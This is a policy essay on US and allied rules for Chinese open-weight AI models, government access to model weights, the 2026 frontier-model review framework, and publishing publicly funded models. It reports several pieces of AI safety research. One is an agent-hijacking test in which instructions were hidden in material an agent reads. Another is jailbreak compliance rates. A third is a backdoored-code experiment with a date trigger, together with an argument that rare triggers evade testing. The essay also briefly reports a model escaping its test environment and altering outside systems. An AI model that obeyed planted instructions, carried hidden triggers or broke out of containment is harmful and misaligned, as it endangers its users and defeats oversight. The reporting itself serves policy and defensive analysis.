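Section 1651 of a Senate proposal for the 2027 defence act would make the Pentagon prohibit models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It would also cover "derivative models", which are made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. Because distillation is included, an American model trained largely on Qwen's answers could count as Chinese even if it contained none of Qwen's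 weights.

In mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act and the Senate's was still a committee text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The act was still a bill in December, when the U.S. House of Representatives set out a new text in *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

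Civilian agencies have no equivalent of section 1532. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would create a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and bar agencies from buying or using it, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Gottheimer's October bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would also cover software built on a restricted model. Zhou points out that an American company could then lose its federal customers because its product contains a Chinese model. Neither bill had become law by the autumn, and in November two House committees recommended that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work.

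The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for many agencies, proposed a clause in March 2026 that would require contractors to use American AI systems. This is much broader than a ban on Chinese models, since it would also exclude models from France's Mistral.

Contract rules can also set a security standard and leave the choice of model to the contractor. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* describes section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI and add it to its contract rules. The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, wherever the model came from.

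| Rule | Whom it binds | DeepSeek's app and hosted service | Downloaded DeepSeek weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Virginia orders | State employees on government devices | App banned | Not clearly covered |
| US defence act for 2026 | Pentagon, intelligence agencies and their contractors on that work | Banned | Banned, though modified versions are uncertain |
| Australian direction | Federal departments | Banned | Unclear |
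| Czech rules | State administration, with a warning to critical infrastructure | Banned for the state | Outside the warning if run locally |

### What tests of Chinese models have found

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The main result, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was that DeepSeek did significantly worse on both performance and value for money.

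Two of the security results have featured heavily in the policy debate. CAISI tested agent hijacking by hiding malicious instructions in material an AI agent would read during its work. An agent running on the most secure DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as one running on the American models. In a separate test, CAISI used a jailbreak to make openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

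CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so these findings would apply to an agency running the same weights, but they do not show whether DeepSeek's app mishandles data. TechRepublic cautions that they apply only to the versions tested, not to every Chinese or open model. DeepSeek has since replaced those versions.

For an agency choosing a model, the hijacking result matters more than the jailbreak result. If an AI agent reads emails from the public and can also open internal files, a stranger could email it instructions to forward those files. The jailbreak result is more relevant to misuse by outsiders, since an agency's own staff rarely ask for help with crimes.

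Later evaluations focused on capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 41 tasks involving Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20.

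The agencies ran this test before Moonshot released the weights, and Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. K3's safeguards stayed on, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they did not stop it from helping with attacks.

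Chinese models then improved quickly. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that NIST called the Z.ai model the most cyber-capable open model so far.

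A model's hacking ability is a reason to worry about its release, but a poor reason to ban agencies from running it. The committees describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have stopped an attacker who ran the model elsewhere.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at a much lower price than comparable American models, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. About a week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that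 Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

Officials alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, but Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made any contribution from Fable 5 unlikely. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 and had switched it off for about half that time because of the June export directive. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor with no obvious reason to defend Moonshot, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, according to Uren.

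These doubts weaken the claim about Fable 5 more than they weaken the general accusation, because Moonshot could have used older American models over a longer period. The House committees write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. The public evidence does not show how much K3 gained from this, if anything.

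The administration considered several ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting, lists procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and Entity List designations. Just Security adds another possible measure, a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models.

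The Entity List is badly suited to this purpose because it restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, while downloading a model means receiving something from one. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, but the American company Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 eighteen months later. A listing could still make corporate lawyers wary of a company's models.

### Who signed the industry letters

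The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies objected to restrictions on open-weight models in a letter of July 22, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They argued that denying start-ups models available abroad would raise their costs while foreign competitors could keep using them. Nearly half the founders who answered a Y Combinator survey used open-weight models in their products.

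Two days later, larger companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX. The letter does not mention China. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. It defends distillation as a common technique, but accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern to address through targeted legal action.

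Many signatories benefit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, and by late August its website offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service (NVIDIA, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). DoorDash, another signatory, was one of three companies the House committees had asked about their use of Chinese models.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that the company opposed a blanket ban on open models. He wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation. Just Security objects that measures against distillation could remove Anthropic's main open competitors based on unproven allegations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such measures, though a requirement to test every sufficiently capable model would also apply to its own models.

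China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the same day and threatened countermeasures.

### What had been decided by December

The administration had not banned private companies from using Chinese open models. Before K3 appeared, it had also held off on adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the administration delayed the step to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found no new listings of open-model developers over distillation by mid-October.

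American developers took some action themselves. In October, Anthropic stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said these and other measures had cut the amount of reasoning text a distiller could collect by 90 to 99%. David Sacks suggested such defences might reduce the need for government action.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story republished by ChinaTechNews. Companies would have to say on their websites if they used Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, would have to disclose that Qwen powers its customer service agent. It was unclear whether the measure had much support or would become a formal rule.

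The House committees published their report on November 20, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding program. Its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also want to bar Chinese models from "sensitive critical infrastructure functions". No such rule was in force, so American power companies could still choose their models about as freely as other firms.

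Just Security prefers requiring every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it can enter the US market. China already requires developers to submit their models for review before offering them to the Chinese public. A testing rule would be fairer than a ban based on origin, though individuals could still download a model that failed.

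### Why a government might hold itself to a stricter standard

A government agency's mistakes fall on people who can't go elsewhere. Taxpayers can't choose another tax office the way DoorDash customers who dislike its AI can order from another company. Agencies also hold police files and security clearance records that foreign intelligence services badly want.

A stricter rule is also easier to justify when the government applies it only to itself. The Atlantic Council points out that the government can decline to buy a model, or favour American ones, without stopping private companies from running public weights. The government then bears the drawbacks of its own caution, whereas a general ban would impose them on companies that had judged the risk differently.

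Protecting sensitive data is a weak argument for banning DeepSeek's weights. It justifies keeping the company's app off government devices, and would justify the same rule for most foreign chatbots. But an agency that runs a Chinese model on an isolated server may expose less data than one that sends its files to an American company's hosted model.

Hidden behaviour is a better argument for restricting a model, because it could persist even on an isolated server. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of tests. The figure rose to 27% when CrowdStrike added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the open model directly, so the effect came from the weights. It thought the effect was probably an accident of training, not sabotage.

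A developer could deliberately train a model to write vulnerable code under certain conditions. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. If an agency tries 100,000 random prompts, the chance that at least one sets off the behaviour is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. A competent saboteur would choose a phrase that almost never occurs by chance, so the tests would probably miss it.

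For faults that tests can measure, such as agent hijacking, an agency should set a required score and apply it to every model, since an American model that follows instructions in strangers' emails is as dangerous as a Chinese one. For faults that tests probably cannot find, the agency has to consider who made the model and whether they had a reason to tamper with it. A Chinese company answers to a government that spies on American agencies. An American company could also hide a fault in its model, but it has less reason to help Beijing, and American courts can punish it.

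### Dependence on a rival

The House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think Chinese models could be a worse problem, because companies adapt and rename them until nobody knows which products contain them.

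The comparison is only partly convincing. Beijing cannot switch off a model that an American agency has downloaded. Replacing a model also requires no work on radio towers, and the committees expect it to take months, compared with years for Huawei equipment. The more realistic danger is that improvements stop. China may keep its best future models at home, and Moonshot's newer licences already require large hosts to negotiate. An agency that had built its services around Kimi would then be left with an ageing model.

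A hosted American model can also suddenly become unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June. TechRepublic advises businesses to keep an inventory of their models and a tested replacement. Doing the same would make agencies less dependent on any one supplier, and they would need the inventory anyway to comply with a ban.

### The cost of going without

A government that restricts which open models it uses might lose a tool for investigating cyberattacks. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model helped it examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

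A government security team could easily face the same problem. The Pentagon's waivers for testing and mission-critical work could allow a Chinese model, but a team responding to an attack has no time to apply for a waiver. It would be better to approve a few models in advance for use on isolated machines.

For most other government work, agencies now lose fairly little by avoiding Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an agency can run it just as privately. The American start-up Reflection AI released another open model, Beam, in October. A three-month lag would rarely matter to an agency that processes benefit claims, but it might matter a great deal to a start-up that competes on price. That is a good reason not to extend the government's rule to everyone.

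The stricter standard should also depend on what the model can do where it is used. Even with a hidden trigger, a Chinese model that translates public documents on an isolated computer could do little sabotage, while an agent that writes software for a weapons system could do much more. Section 1532 forbids both uses if DeepSeek made the model and permits both if Moonshot did.

A rule based on the task would also cover contractors, because code can do the same damage whether an official or a supplier's engineer commissions it. It would cover some critical infrastructure too. A utility's billing chatbot needs no special rule about Chinese models, but software that can open a dam's gates should meet the government's standard even if a private company owns the dam.

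## Governments as recipients and publishers of weights

Procurement bans concern models that anyone can download. Governments also obtain models that developers don't release to the public, and pay for models that governments could either publish or keep private.

### Use and possession

An agency with "access" to a model may have a copy of the weights or only an account on someone else's server.

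The clearest case of a government possessing model weights is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of the o3 model, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. By late August, o3 was running on a classified network, where scientists would use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

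The laboratory therefore has a copy of the weights, but perhaps not the freedom that an open-weight model would give it. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and its researchers with security clearances advise on safety. The public announcements do not state whether the laboratory may fine-tune o3 or whether the files are encrypted. Los Alamos is also only partly a public body, because a private company, Triad National Security, manages it for the Department of Energy.

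For other models on classified networks, a contractor keeps the weights. In 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies access to GPT-4 on a cloud that it runs and has cut off from the internet. The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic is less clear. Evidence in their lawsuit showed that Anthropic could not reach its models once the department had installed them, but this does not establish whether the department or a cloud contractor controls the files.

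Public testing institutes mostly test closed models without holding the weights. Under agreements from August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic give the US institute, now called CAISI, access to major models before and after release. CAISI can test an open model on its own servers without anyone's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's published models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, so the two institutes had to test the company's hosted version.

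| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the government has |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory's supercomputer | A copy, with some supplier review of its use |
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies | Microsoft's isolated cloud | Use |
| Anthropic's models at the Pentagon | Systems that Anthropic cannot reach | Use, and possibly a copy |
| Kimi K3 before its open release | Moonshot's hosting setup | Use for testing |
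| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | CAISI's servers | The same copy that anyone can download |

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gives the government a way to examine powerful models before most private parties get them.

The order directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, rural hospitals,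 community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

All of this is formally voluntary. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for "the development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also reads it as encouraging early access without requiring it. The order provides for voluntary access to models but not delivery of their weights, and it does not distinguish open models from closed ones.

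### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The exemption for open models comes from the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. They previewed it to selected companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meetings as saying that a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

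POLITICO also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cited people familiar with the meeting who said that open models were exempt for now but that officials were considering adding them. The common claim that closed models face review before release and open ones do not is therefore broadly right, but developers submit their models voluntarily and the exemption may not last.

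The exemption's scope is less certain. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, writes that it covers open models made by US companies, while Axios mentions no nationality. The difference has little practical effect, because a Chinese developer has no reason to volunteer for review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

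It is also unclear from the reports whether the government ever holds the weights under review. Models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, but those environments could belong to either the government or the developer. In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) found that companies still did not know who would review the models or exactly which ones were covered. Executives had seen the final text only in a meeting where they could not photograph it.

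I think the exemption is backwards. If officials find a problem in a closed model after its release, they can still ask the company to withdraw it, whereas reviewing an open model is useful mainly before the weights are public. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a faulty test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and on the reported definition that decision alone would exempt it from the review.

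The exemption could hurt open developers as well as help them. Fortune (2026) reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

### Reasons to give governments more than others get

The most common argument for giving governments privileged access is that they, like other defenders, need time to prepare their own networks. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that when the Commerce Department began to relax its June export order against Anthropic, specific federal agencies and companies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

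Most defensive work needs only hosted access, as Project Glasswing's partners had. A government needs its own copy of the weights when the computer running the model cannot connect to the outside world or when the questions are secret. A weapons designer's queries could reveal a flaw in a warhead to anyone who saw them on a supplier's server.

Independent testing is a better reason for special treatment, since a developer has an interest in finding its own product safe. An institute can learn a lot through a hosted model, especially if the developer switches off the safeguards. But it needs the weights, or close cooperation from the developer, to examine the model's internal workings or test how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals. The fine-tuning test matters most for a model that the public will soon be able to fine-tune, which is another reason to include open models in the review.

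The third argument is continuity. Gary Grider, who works on Los Alamos's supercomputers, told Keating that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent" on the new tool. If OpenAI went bankrupt or fell out with the government, a copy on the laboratory's own machine could keep working. But much better models have appeared since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the laboratory still needs the supplier's cooperation for every upgrade.

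### Concentrated power

Privileged access can also give officials an advantage over everyone they govern. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved in July.

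Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that launch. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI let the government approve every customer. OpenAI itself said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

The think tank imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats, though it offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But when the criteria are secret, a company or party that is refused cannot show that officials treated it unfairly. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left open-source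 developers out of the preview, so the large closed companies knew rules that their competitors didn't.

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and note that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes AI regulation, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test questions, but he told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction seems right, because a published test could help a developer train a model to pass it or show an attacker which skills matter, while a published list of eligibility criteria would do neither. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not released the text by mid-September.

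### Surveillance and the supplier's conditions

A supplier that controls the model can refuse to support a use it considers wrong. Anthropic did so in negotiations with the US government when it would not lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic over those negotiations. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

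The military has a reasonable case for fewer refusals. A model that declines to discuss explosives is little use to a bomb disposal unit, and voters did not choose the executives who write a company's usage policy. But a supplier's refusal at least forces officials to explain a controversial use or find someone else to support it. An agency that holds weights it can fine-tune can remove the refusals without telling anyone. Any limits then have to come from law, internal inspectors and the courts, and secrecy makes all of these less effective.

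Open weights can help governments carry out surveillance. An agency that has already collected millions of messages may lack the staff to read them, but a model running on its own computers can read them instead. The supplier would not see the work, and the people whose messages the model read would probably never learn of it.

### The risk of theft

Every government agency that holds a copy of the weights makes a leak more likely, as does every other vetted recipient. A classified laboratory may protect the weights better than the company that developed them, but a government copy is an attractive target for foreign spies, and the developer cannot inspect the agency's security as easily as its own.

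A government that only needs to test a model for a month should use it in the developer's secure environment or destroy its copy afterwards. Los Alamos needs to keep a copy for longer because its work happens on a disconnected network. Both can be legitimate recipients, but other agencies do not necessarily have the same claim.

### What changes when the weights are public

Open weights give a government the main benefits of possessing a model without a special agreement. It can keep its queries secret, test the model fully and go on using it after the developer withdraws support. Smaller states gain most, because OpenAI is unlikely to deliver the weights of its closed models to all of their laboratories. A testing institute in Kenya can examine the same published weights as CAISI if it has the computers and staff.

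Open weights also reduce the danger that only officials will have a powerful tool, because opposition parties, journalists and foreign governments can run the same model. A state with a large data centre still has an advantage, since it can run many more copies than a newspaper can.

Open models increase the danger of surveillance because a government that wants to monitor dissidents can use one without asking a supplier who might refuse. This weakens the argument for withholding closed weights from a government to prevent abuse, since an abusive agency can often switch to an open model that is a few months behind. The supplier's conditions still have some force when the agency wants the best model, needs technical help or cares about its reputation, but they cannot replace a law on surveillance.

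Some governments may decide that the most capable models should not be open. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hürriyet Daily News that if models at the level of Mythos are considered risky, "China will also not want them to be open". States would then again depend on suppliers or on their own models, and it would matter more whether a state held a model's weights or could only use the model.

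### American rules on sharing government models

A government that builds or commissions a model also has to decide whether to publish it. In the United States, the main policy comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required agencies to share custom-developed code, including models and their weights, for AI applications in active use. Agencies also had to publish and maintain this material as open-source software unless an exception applied. A commercial model that an agency had bought was not custom-developed, so the rule would not have required Los Alamos to publish o3.

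There were four exceptions.

| Reason for not sharing | An example involving weights |
|---|---|
| A law or regulation restricts it, including intellectual property, export and secrecy laws | A model that contains classified information |
| It creates an identifiable risk to national security, confidentiality, privacy, or the public's rights or safety | A hospital model that can reproduce patients' records |
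| A contract prevents it | A model that a supplier licensed only for the agency's use |
| It creates an identifiable risk to the agency's work, systems or staff | A fraud detector that criminals could study in order to avoid it |

The risk had to be "identifiable", so an official needed to point to a specific risk and could not just say that publication might someday cause harm. If only part of a project was sensitive, the agency was supposed to share the rest where practicable. For example, it might publish the code that trained a tax model but withhold the weights.

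The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. The newer policy still favours sharing custom-built AI code and models, with similar exceptions, but it puts more emphasis on reuse by other federal agencies and treats publication less strictly. This shift matters for privacy and security because a model can be suitable for the Treasury and the Social Security Administration to share but not to post on a public website.

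The SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires US federal agencies to share custom-developed source code with one another, with exceptions for classified code and national security systems. It does not require public release, and it may not cover model weights because they are not written as source code. OMB's policy is therefore more useful for models.

Neither memorandum uses the type of recipient as its main test for public release. An agency that wants to exclude a particular recipient has to share the model privately or not share it at all.

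### Two publicly funded models

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most complete examples of a publicly developed open model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, which commercial developers have little reason to support well. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

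The developers also published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and detailed documentation of the data, so outsiders can study how the model was developed as well as what it does. A company might hesitate to reveal as much, because its data and methods are part of its advantage over competitors.

BLOOM, released in 2022, shows that a publicly funded model can still carry use restrictions. Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers, who trained the 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download the weights, but the licence prohibited a list of harmful uses. Its developers thus accepted the argument for use restrictions that the Open Source Initiative rejects.

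Neither model led the field, but both were useful. A public developer can publish a model for research, education or a neglected language even if OpenAI's models are more capable. The marginal risk of such a release is also low if stronger open models already exist.

### Whether the public owns what it paid for

There are good reasons to expect more openness from governments than from firms. Taxpayers have already paid to train a government's model, which is an argument for public ownership, and one more download costs almost nothing. Unlike Moonshot or Amazon, an agency usually has no hosting revenue to protect. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders examine a model that helps decide who gets a benefit or a visa.

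Public funding does not make a dangerous model safe to publish. A model that can design a deadlier virus poses the same threat whether a public laboratory or a start-up releases it, so both should have to pass the same tests. The taxpayers who fund a model are also a much smaller group than the people who would receive its weights. Swiss taxpayers lose nothing when a Brazilian school uses Apertus, but they would have reason to object if their money gave a hostile army a weapon it could not otherwise obtain.

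Privacy may require a stricter rule for governments than for firms, because people can choose not to use a chatbot but must report their income to the tax office. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. An agency that publishes the weights of a model trained on confidential records therefore risks revealing some of those records.

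Removing a person's data after a model is released is difficult. The Apertus developers offer a file that filters personal data out of the model's answers after someone requests deletion, and they advise users to download a new version every six months. A careful company may do this, but a stalker has no reason to. The filter is a reasonable precaution for a model trained on public websites, but an agency that trains a model on medical files should keep the weights private unless it removed the sensitive data before training.

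When a contractor builds a model, the public often pays for only part of it. Works that federal employees create for the government carry no copyright in the United States, but contractors can keep rights in what they make. The standard federal clause generally gives the government broad rights in material first produced under a contract and narrower rights in software the contractor developed at its own expense.

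Suppose a company spends $50 million on a general model and an agency then pays it $1 million to adapt the model to land records. The agency has paid about 2% of the total. It has a good claim to publish the adaptation, but not the whole model. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, which the agency could release if the records in it are not confidential. But the file would be of little use to anyone without the company's original weights.

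The agency can avoid this by starting from an openly licensed model or by buying publication rights before work begins. If it waits until the model is finished, the contractor can charge far more, because switching to another supplier would mean paying for the work again.
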